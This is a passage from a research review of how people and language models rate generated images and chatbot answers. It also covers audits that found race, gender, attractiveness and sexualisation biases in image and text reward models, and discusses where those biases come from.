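Studies of images can avoid automatic scores by asking people to rate each attribute. Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson (2025), in *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, recruited more than 40 AI researchers, who each compared about 30 pairs of images. The images came from open generators and a standard set of prompts. For each pair, the rater used a five-point scale to say which image was better overall and on six attributes:

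- aesthetics
- artefacts, such as stray sparkles or unfinished patches
- anatomy, including the shapes of objects
- composition, meaning the location and number of things in the prompt
- object adherence, meaning whether the image contains the objects in the prompt
- style, including colour

Overall ratings correlated strongly with every attribute except object adherence, and the correlation with aesthetics was among the strongest. Parthasarathy and colleagues suggest that people may care relatively little about object adherence.

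This resembles the results for music, but "object adherence" is only part of following a prompt. Composition covers things like whether a cup is to the left of a plate or whether there are three cats, and style often comes from the prompt too. Composition and style were both strongly related to the overall rating, so the result doesn't show that people ignore the prompt.

Object adherence may also have differed too rarely between paired images to correlate strongly with the overall choice. Suppose that in 5% of pairs one image lacks a requested object and always loses, while in the rest both images contain every requested object and the winner depends on something else. The correlation between object adherence and the overall choice would then be about 0.22. If one image lacked an object in half of the pairs instead, the correlation would be 0.71. Parthasarathy and colleagues could check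 this by looking only at the pairs in which raters saw a difference in object adherence.

The strong correlations could partly reflect how much a rater liked an image overall, because one person gave all seven ratings for a pair and no one else rated it. A rater who loved an image may have been generous about its anatomy, much as CMI-Pref's annotators seem to have let one answer influence the other.

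AI researchers are also not typical raters, since many have practice spotting faults in generated images. Parthasarathy and colleagues addressed this by having college students rate a subset of the pairs. The correlations between the two groups' ratings ranged from 0.75 to 0.88, so the researchers' judgements don't seem to have been unusual, although college students aren't representative of the public either.

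### When a model judges the images

Developers increasingly use language models in place of human raters, so it matters whether the models reward the same attributes. Parthasarathy and colleagues gave the same pairs to several language models that can process images. GPT-4o's overall ratings correlated with people's at 0.46, close to PickScore's 0.50.

The models' overall ratings were similar to people's, but the correlations among their ratings differed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's overall rating was closely tied to object adherence, while people's was tied more closely to style and artefacts. A generator tuned on Claude's judgements might therefore learn to include every requested object while its style gets somewhat worse, even though Claude and people often pick the same winner. GPT-4o's ratings of the six attributes were almost unrelated to one another, whereas people's ratings of some attributes,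 such as anatomy and artefacts, tended to go together.

Parthasarathy and colleagues interpret the weaker links as a sign that the models have not learned how people relate these attributes, but the way they collected the ratings could also explain the difference. People saw all seven questions on one screen, while the prompt for the models asked about one attribute at a time. A person's answers could therefore influence one another, but GPT-4o gave each answer without seeing the others. GPT-4o may have distinguished the attributes better than people did, or its ratings may have been so noisy that any links disappeared. Asking people one question at a time, on different days, would make the comparison fairer.

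Tests of single attributes somewhat support the less flattering explanation. Parthasarathy and colleagues built simple images with known answers, such as a computer-drawn body whose joints were either normal or impossibly bent. Guessing would be right about half the time.

| Task | Human evaluator | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the body anatomically possible? | 78.2% | 51.6% | 52.0% |
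| Are the objects in the right positions? | 99% | 75.2% | 71.0% |
| Is the picture in the requested style? | 79% | 61.8% | 60.4% |

The models often rejected energetic but physically possible poses, such as someone kicking a football. A model that can't recognise a distorted body can't give anatomy the weight that people do, however accurate it is overall. Both models date from 2024 and newer ones may do much better, so these numbers don't show what current models can do, but they are a reason to test a judge on separate attributes before relying on it.

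### Length and formatting in text

Text has an attribute that is trivial to measure: length, which increased when Ferrara and colleagues tuned a language model on real raters' choices.

An analyst who has votes between chatbots can try to separate length from everything else by adding a term to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B) + γ · (length of A − length of B))

Here r is each chatbot's general strength, and γ measures how much a longer answer helps. The regression can estimate both because the gap in length varies from one prompt to the next while the chatbots stay the same. If A does better against B on the prompts where A's answer is much longer, γ will be positive.

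Suppose chatbot A wins 60% of its comparisons with chatbot B, which gives it a lead of 0.41 in the ordinary formula. If A's answers are 200 words longer on average and γ is 0.2 per 100 words, length accounts for about 0.40 of that lead, and the adjusted formula would score the two chatbots almost equally.

Whether that adjustment is fair depends on what the extra 200 words contain. If A repeats the question and adds an unwanted summary, the adjustment removes an undeserved advantage. If A includes a worked example that B left out, the adjustment penalises A for being more useful. The votes and word counts would be the same in both cases, much as with the shared biases that Ferrara and colleagues studied.

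Formatting is hard to separate from length, just as musicality was hard to separate from adherence. An analyst can add terms to the regression for the number of headings, bullet points and bolded words, but long answers usually have more of all three. The estimate of the combined effect of length and formatting may be fairly reliable even when the separate weights aren't.

An experiment would avoid much of this. Researchers could take one answer, remove its headings and bullet points without changing the wording, and have people choose between the two versions. Any preference would then have to come from the formatting. Length is harder to test because it is difficult to shorten an answer without removing something a reader might want.

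### How the findings compare

| Source | Method | Whose judgements | Attribute | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cideron and colleagues | Pick the clip with the higher automatic score | Users of MusicLM | Prompt adherence | Matches 51.6% of choices |
| Cideron and colleagues | Pick the clip with the higher automatic score | Users of MusicLM | Sound quality | Matches 53.3% of choices |
| Cideron and colleagues | Shorten the audio to 3–5 seconds | Users of MusicLM | Structure, quality and adherence together | Accuracy falls from 60% to 56% |
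| Kim and colleagues | Add the prompt to the audio | Mostly Prolific participants | Prompt adherence | Gain of 0.3–0.4 points, within chance |
| Ma and colleagues | Regression on predicted scores | Users of Music Arena | Musicality and prompt adherence | Weights of 1.23 and 0.20 |
| Ma and colleagues | Pick the clip with the higher automatic score | Users of Music Arena | Production quality | Matches 67.5% of votes |
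| Parthasarathy and colleagues | Correlation between human ratings | AI researchers | Six image attributes | Strong for all except object adherence |
| Ferrara and colleagues | Compare answers before and after DPO | Raters of chatbot answers | Length | Answers become longer |

The most consistent finding is that general appeal predicts people's choices better than adherence to the prompt does. On Music Arena, musicality is a better predictor than adherence. For images, aesthetics is closely tied to the overall rating, while the presence of requested objects is not. The evidence on text concerns length, so it neither supports nor contradicts this finding.

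In both music and images, though, people were usually choosing between outputs that followed the prompt at least in part. Someone who asks for a waltz and hears two passable waltzes will choose the nicer one, and that vote doesn't show how they would have reacted to a march. A reward model trained on many such votes may learn very little about adherence to the prompt, even if its raters would always have rejected the march.

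## Audits of finished reward models

An audit needs only a finished reward model and some outputs to score, whereas ablations and regressions need a record of people's votes. Outsiders can therefore run an audit even if the developer has published nothing about its raters.

In a counterfactual audit, researchers change one attribute of an output and compare the scores. For the prompt "a photo of a doctor", they might score two pictures with the same room, pose and lighting, one showing a man and the other a woman. If nothing else differs, any gap in the scores comes from the doctor's gender. In an optimisation audit, researchers change outputs step by step to raise their scores, then measure what else has changed. This can reveal effects that researchers hadn't thought to test with matched pairs.

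### Race and gender in image scores

Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, ran both kinds of audit on image reward models. PickScore, ImageReward and HPS had learned from people's choices between images, unlike CLIP and VQAScore. CLIP and VQAScore both measure how well an image matches a text, but VQAScore does this by using a question-answering model to check whether the image shows what the text describes.

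The matched images came from three collections. CausalFace contains artificial faces that vary in race, gender, age and pose, while SocialCounterfactuals and PAIRS show people of different races and genders in similar jobs and settings. The prompts named an occupation or a trait, as in "a photo of a trustworthy person". For each reward model, collection and prompt, the researchers fitted

score = β₀ + β₁ · race + β₂ · gender + β₃ · (race × gender) + error

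after rescaling the scores to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose White men average 0.20, and the coefficients are −0.30 for a Black subject, +0.10 for a woman and −0.15 for the combination. White women then average 0.30, Black men −0.10 and Black women −0.15. The last coefficient is needed because, in this example, being a woman raises a White subject's score but lowers a Black subject's.

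On average, 27.4 of the 30 prompts with the largest gender gaps named an occupation. The gaps followed US employment statistics, with men's faces scoring higher for mostly male jobs and women's for mostly female ones. But men's faces also scored higher for many mostly female jobs, while the reverse didn't happen. The effect was weaker in SocialCounterfactuals, where a uniform or a background also indicates the person's job.

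If a score treats a man as a likelier match for "plumber", a generator tuned to maximise it can score highest by drawing only men. One could defend the score itself, because most plumbers are men, but maximising it does not require keeping women at their real share of the trade.

HPS and ImageReward ranked White subjects highest and Asian subjects lowest, even for unflattering prompts such as "dishonest". They therefore seem to score White faces higher whatever the prompt, as they might score a sharper picture higher. VQAScore ranked White subjects highest for positive traits and much lower for negative ones, which looks more like a stereotype that associates White people with good qualities.

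These images are not perfect counterfactuals. Abdel Magid and colleagues acknowledge that images in a matched set can also differ in earrings, facial hair or small background details. The race rankings held across collections and prompts, so such differences are less likely to explain them.

### What changes when images are optimised

For the optimisation audit, Abdel Magid and colleagues tested image generators that turn random noise and a prompt into a picture in one step. They used ReNO, which adjusts the noise 100 times, each time in the direction that raises the reward model's score, without changing the generator.

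The first set of prompts described people doing everyday things, such as "full body photo of a Black male riding a bike". A classifier checked the pictures for sexual content before and after optimisation. PickScore raised the share of flagged pictures by an average of 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 for male subjects. The increase in bare skin was 2.3 times as large for women. PickScore had the biggest effect of all the rewards tested, including an artificial one that depends only on fine image detail and wasn't trained on any data. The optimisation process alone therefore can't explain the whole increase.

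The second experiment tested whether people's apparent race would change when the prompt didn't mention race. The researchers searched for noise that made a generator draw, for example, a Black female doctor from a prompt that asked only for a doctor. They then optimised that noise and classified the person's race again.

| Reward | Images of non-White subjects that became White |
|---|---|
| HPS | 89.2% |
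| ImageReward | 76.1% |
| CLIP | 36.2% |

For Black subjects alone, the figure was above 80% with both HPS and ImageReward. Subjects who started out White nearly always stayed White. ImageReward also turned more than 39% of the images of women into images that the classifier labelled male, and CLIP did the same to more than 26%.

A return to the generator's default is not enough to explain the result. The starting images were unusual, since generators seldom produce a Black female doctor unless prompted to, so any disturbance to the noise might bring back the default, which is often a White person. But when Abdel Magid and colleagues lowered the scores instead of raising them, non-White subjects mostly stayed non-White, so the direction of the reward evidently matters.

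The classifier is a bigger worry. It assigned race by comparing CLIP's summary of each image with CLIP's summaries of photographs of people who had stated their own race. HPS is also built on CLIP, so optimising for HPS could change CLIP's summary of an image more than it changes what a person would see. ImageReward is built on a different model, BLIP, and produced a similar drift, which is reassuring. Having people label a sample of the images would be a better check.

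The percentages also aren't a fair ranking of the reward models. ReNO's default settings multiply CLIP's score by 0.01, ImageReward's by 1 and HPS's by 5 because the scores are in different units. Some of the gap between 36% and 89% may reflect how strongly each reward influenced the optimization.

### Attractive faces

Neither of those experiments involved raters. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) first studied a bias in people and then looked for it in reward models.

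The analysis covered 47 participants recruited through Prolific, who each ranked 20 sets of four faces. They believed that all the faces were AI-generated, but two in each set were real photographs. Some participants ranked the faces by "image fidelity/quality" and others by "aesthetic preference". Everyone then rated each face's attractiveness from 0 to 100.

The main test compared only the two real photographs in each set, since neither could contain a generator's mistakes. Participants tended to give a higher rank to the face they found more attractive, under both the fidelity instruction (p = 0.0018) and the aesthetic one (p = 0.0006). This tendency was stronger under the aesthetic instruction (p = 0.028).

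Mannering and colleagues point out that people rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, so ranking a face highly may have raised its rating. The photographs may also have differed in quality. A professional portrait usually has better lighting than a snapshot and makes its subject look better, so a participant could have ranked it higher for the lighting. Neither problem easily explains why the wording of the instruction made a difference.

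The researchers also used the rankings to simulate a leaderboard, where image generators gain points by winning comparisons. When real faces with an average attractiveness rating of 34.1 competed against generated faces averaging 67.9, the generated faces finished about 124 leaderboard points ahead, equivalent to winning about 67% of comparisons under the usual formula. When the real faces were more attractive by about ten rating points, they led by only 12 leaderboard points. Because the researchers chose the faces for their attractiveness, the simulation shows that attractiveness could distort a leaderboard, but not how much it distorts existing ones.

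To test reward models, Mannering and colleagues edited 100 photographs along 40 facial attributes, one at a time and by varying amounts, to produce 16,000 images. They scored each image against the caption "a photo of a face" and measured how closely the score followed the strength of each edit.

| Model | Attribute with the strongest correlation | Correlation with "attractive" |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | Attractive | 0.68 |
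| PickScore | Attractive | 0.64 |
| HPSv3 | Attractive | 0.52 |
| MPS | Attractive | 0.49 |
| ImageReward | Narrow eyes (−0.39) | 0.30 |
| CLIP | Heavy make-up (−0.33) | Not among the top five |
| LAION-Aesthetics | Blond hair (0.37) | Not among the top five |

Mannering and colleagues use CLIP and LAION-Aesthetics as controls, describing both as not trained on human preferences. That is true of CLIP, but LAION-Aesthetics was trained on people's ratings of how good images looked. It is better treated as evidence that not every model of human taste focuses on attractive faces than as a control.

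An edit meant to make a face more attractive may also smooth its skin or change the lighting. The researchers therefore tested HPSv3, the only one of these preference models trained partly on real photographs, on two collections of unedited faces. In both, its scores correlated at 0.35 with human labels of attractiveness, so attractiveness accounted for about 12% of the variation in scores. In a regression that drops weak predictors as a penalty rises, "attractive" remained at much higher penalties than any other attribute.

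When a language model wrote a detailed caption for each edited image, the correlation usually fell, and for ImageReward it disappeared. Across 50,000 faces that five generators made from detailed prompts, the scores of the four most affected reward models had correlations of 0.07 to 0.35 with predicted attractiveness. The much larger correlations from the edited photographs are therefore a poor estimate of the effect in ordinary use.

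Optimisation can make even a modest bias obvious. Mannering and colleagues used ReNO to raise HPSv2.1 scores for the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face". The average predicted attractiveness of one generator's faces rose from 0.15 to 0.87, on a scale from 0 to 1, in 20 steps. Optimising for the reward overrode an explicit request, much as it does with HPSv3 when a prompt asks for blur. The attractiveness predictor is imperfect, with 81% accuracy on labelled photographs, but its errors are unlikely to explain so large a change.

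In another test with 300 faces, 61 changed from male to female and only three from female to male. Abdel Magid and colleagues found the opposite for ImageReward and CLIP. The two audits do agree about CLIP, whose score rose as faces in Mannering and colleagues' edited photographs became more masculine and fell as they gained make-up. The direction of the gender bias seems to depend on the reward model.

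Mannering and colleagues suggest that annotation instructions may explain why ImageReward is the least affected preference model. Pick-a-Pic's instructions told users to click the image they personally preferred, and those for HPS's dataset mentioned personal aesthetic appeal. ImageReward's instructions put less weight on personal taste, and its raters described and scored the images before ranking them, which may have slowed them down.

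The experiment with people supports this idea, but the comparison between reward models adds little support because ImageReward also had different raters, images and a different starting model. Its instructions did not prevent other biases, since ImageReward produced one of the strongest drifts towards White subjects.

A developer can remove most of the attractiveness effect after training by adjusting the score:

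adjusted score = score + β₀ · predicted attractiveness + β₁

If β₀ is −2, a face with a predicted attractiveness of 0.9 loses one point more than a face at 0.4. For HPSv3 on one generator's images, this kind of adjustment reduced the correlation from 0.33 to 0.09. The adjustment relies on another model's predictions of attractiveness, which are based on the judgments of a particular group of raters.

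### Whose opinions text rewards match

Researchers can audit text reward models by comparing their scores with opinion surveys. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) used seven open reward models to score every possible answer to 493 questions from Pew surveys in the United States. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results may not hold for current ones.

Elle converted the scores for each question into percentages that add up to 100, then compared them with the answers of 60 demographic groups. For a question with three ordered answers, scores of 1, 0 and −1 become 67%, 24% and 9%. If a group's answers split 30%, 40% and 30%, the match is 0.71, where 1 is perfect. To calculate the match, Elle added up how much opinion would have to move between neighbouring answers to make the two sets of percentages equal. She then divided that total by the largest possible total and subtracted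 the result from 1.

The order of the groups, from best matched to worst, tended to be similar across reward models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The models best matched people in the American South and people with less formal education, and least matched some religious groups and people with more extreme political views. The order was very consistent for income and political party but less so for ethnicity (0.30) and education (0.42), so the claim about education is weaker.

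A reward model may match a group well without sharing its opinions. A model that gave every answer the same score would split its percentages evenly. It would match the group in the example at 0.97, better than the model that had a preference, but it would match a group that split 80%, 15% and 5% at only 0.63. Reward models that score all answers nearly the same would therefore seem closest to groups whose opinions are divided and furthest from groups that mostly agree. The poor match with people at the political extremes fits this explanation. Elle could test it by measuring how well a model that scores every answer equally matches each group.

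Elle also prompted the reward models to take a group's point of view by giving a short biography, instructing the model to answer as a member of the group, or including a question and answer about the person's background. Most reward models matched a group better without these prompts, and the differences were statistically significant but small, with effect sizes of 0.06 to 0.15. This is unsurprising, because developers train these models to score replies, not to play a role. Adding a sentence about the user to the prompt is therefore a poor substitute for collecting that user's preferences.

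A separate test measured stereotyping with questions, some of which had no justified answer. One example described a Christian and a Muslim running from a bombing and asked who had probably planted the bomb. The reward models differed a lot. The Beaver model never gave its highest score to the answer meaning "unknown", while the smaller of two Pythia models tended to favor that answer even when the text identified the culprit.

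### Agreement with different groups' choices

Survey answers differ greatly from the replies that reward models normally score. *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) returned to the chatbot conversations in PRISM. It measured how often each of nine reward models agreed with each group's choices, then took the difference between the highest and lowest agreement rates.

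| Attribute | Smallest gap among the nine models, in points | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | 7.8 | 16.1 |
| English proficiency | 4.2 | 11.1 |
| Ethnicity | 3.5 | 8.4 |
| Location | 2.7 | 8.1 |
| Age | 1.0 | 5.4 |
| Gender | 0.8 | 5.6 |

The gap between the best and worst groups tends to be larger when there are more groups and each is smaller. If ten groups each supplied 200 comparisons and a reward model truly agreed with all of them 65% of the time, chance alone would produce a gap of about ten points. PRISM has many more religions than genders, and some of the religions have few participants. For one reward model, the religion gap was 10.1 points and could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.22).

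Chance is a less convincing explanation for the gaps by ethnicity and location, which were highly significant for most of the models. But the significance test treats the dozens of comparisons from each person in PRISM as independent, so it probably exaggerates the certainty. Lower agreement also doesn't show that a reward model undervalues a group's tastes, because the group may have asked harder questions or seen replies that were closer in quality.

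Li and colleagues tried to get around this by having language models such as GPT-4o answer controversial questions as a member of each group, and scoring the answers. Answers written as someone from the United States averaged −5.30, compared with −6.10 for Latin America and the Caribbean. Answers written as a non-binary person averaged −6.02, compared with −5.47 for a woman. The questions were the same for every group, which makes the comparison fairer, but no member of these groups wrote any of the answers. If GPT-4o writes a vaguer or more stereotyped answer when it imitates a Latin American, a reward model could score that answer lower for being worse.

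Their proposed remedy continues a reward model's training so that answers written for different groups get similar scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. For a model built on Llama, this reduced the average agreement gap from 5.5 to 3.1 points, but it also lowered scores on standard tests of chat, safety and reasoning by 5 to 11 points. A smaller gap isn't always an improvement, since a reward model that guessed at random would agree with every group equally often.

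Li and colleagues suggest that the reward models favour some regions because more chatbot users or data labellers live there. That is plausible, but they couldn't test it because they had no record of where the labellers lived.

### Raters, outputs or the base model

A bias in a finished reward model's scores can come from at least three sources. The raters may have shared the bias, the reward model may have learned it from the outputs they saw even though they didn't share it, or the base model may have had it before anyone rated anything.

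Christian and colleagues found that Llama's preference for words about achievement, and Gemma's for words about relationships, existed before reward training. For text, this is the best evidence that reward models get preferences from their base models. These preferences reverse when the prompt asks for the worst thing ever instead of the greatest, so they aren't just a tendency to use certain words.

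Christian and colleagues also compared the base models directly by running the formula for the ideal tuned generator backwards. For any two models with probabilities π₁ and π₂, the reward that would turn the first into the second is

r = β · ln(π₂ / π₁) + a constant

This gives large values for nonsense that either model would almost never write. The logarithm is 6.9 for a word whose probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million, but only 0.69 for a word that rises from 30% to 60%. Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied the logarithm by the average of the two probabilities, which gives 0.31 for the common word and nearly zero for the rare one.

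When candidate words for the greatest thing ever were ranked by how much more a small Llama model favored them than a small Gemma model did, "Freedom" came first and "Love" came second to last, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models of different sizes, and the gap generally grew with model size. The calculation used no votes on pairs of replies, although developers had already tuned some of the models.

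However, the base model is only part of the explanation. Christian and colleagues report that, in earlier work, it accounted for about 27% of the variance in the differences between ten reward models' word rankings. Li and colleagues compared two reward models built on the same Mistral base with different preference data. The models' religion gaps were 14.9 and 9.9 points, and their location gaps were 8.1 and 5.1 points. If these differences are more than chance, the training data or the training method must have contributed to them.

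Different biases in image reward models seem to have different origins. PickScore started from CLIP, but its scores rose when Mannering and colleagues added lipstick to a face (a correlation of 0.51), while CLIP's fell (−0.31). PickScore's preference for attractive faces with makeup therefore came from preference training, unless the version of CLIP it started from behaves differently from the one they tested. The origins of racial bias look more mixed. CLIP, which had no preference training, generally ranked Black subjects last, and optimising for its scores turned more than a third of non-White subjects White.

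Even a bias that appears during preference training may not have come from the raters' tastes. Suppose a generator draws 10% of White faces badly and 30% of Black faces badly. Raters compare one of each, always reject a badly drawn face in favour of a good one, and otherwise choose at random. The White face wins 60% of the time:

0.9 × 0.3 + 0.5 × (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3) = 0.60

A reward model that detects race more easily than poor drawing quality could learn to score White faces 0.41 higher. An audit using well-drawn faces would then find a racial bias, although no rater cared about race.

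Something similar might partly explain why PickScore sexualises women. Pick-a-Pic's users wrote their own prompts, so some may have wanted sexual images and chosen them over others. The site banned users who made explicit images, but some such content remained. Abdel Magid and colleagues mention an earlier study that found child sexual abuse material in the dataset. A reward model that ignored the prompt too often could apply those users' preferences even to a picture of someone eating a pizza. The audit doesn't test this explanation.

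The attractiveness study gives the strongest evidence that raters hold the bias it found, because its participants showed that bias when comparing real photographs. But they were not the people whose ratings trained PickScore or HPS, so the study shows that ordinary raters can supply this bias, not that the raters for those models did.

To find where a bias comes from, researchers could train two reward models from the same base on the same pairs of images, one with the real votes and one with the votes shuffled. A bias that remained with shuffled votes would have come from the base model or the training procedure. They could then ask raters to compare matched, equally well-drawn faces. If White faces still won 60% of those comparisons, the raters would have a racial preference, but if the rate fell to 50%, the generator's bad drawings would be the likelier cause.
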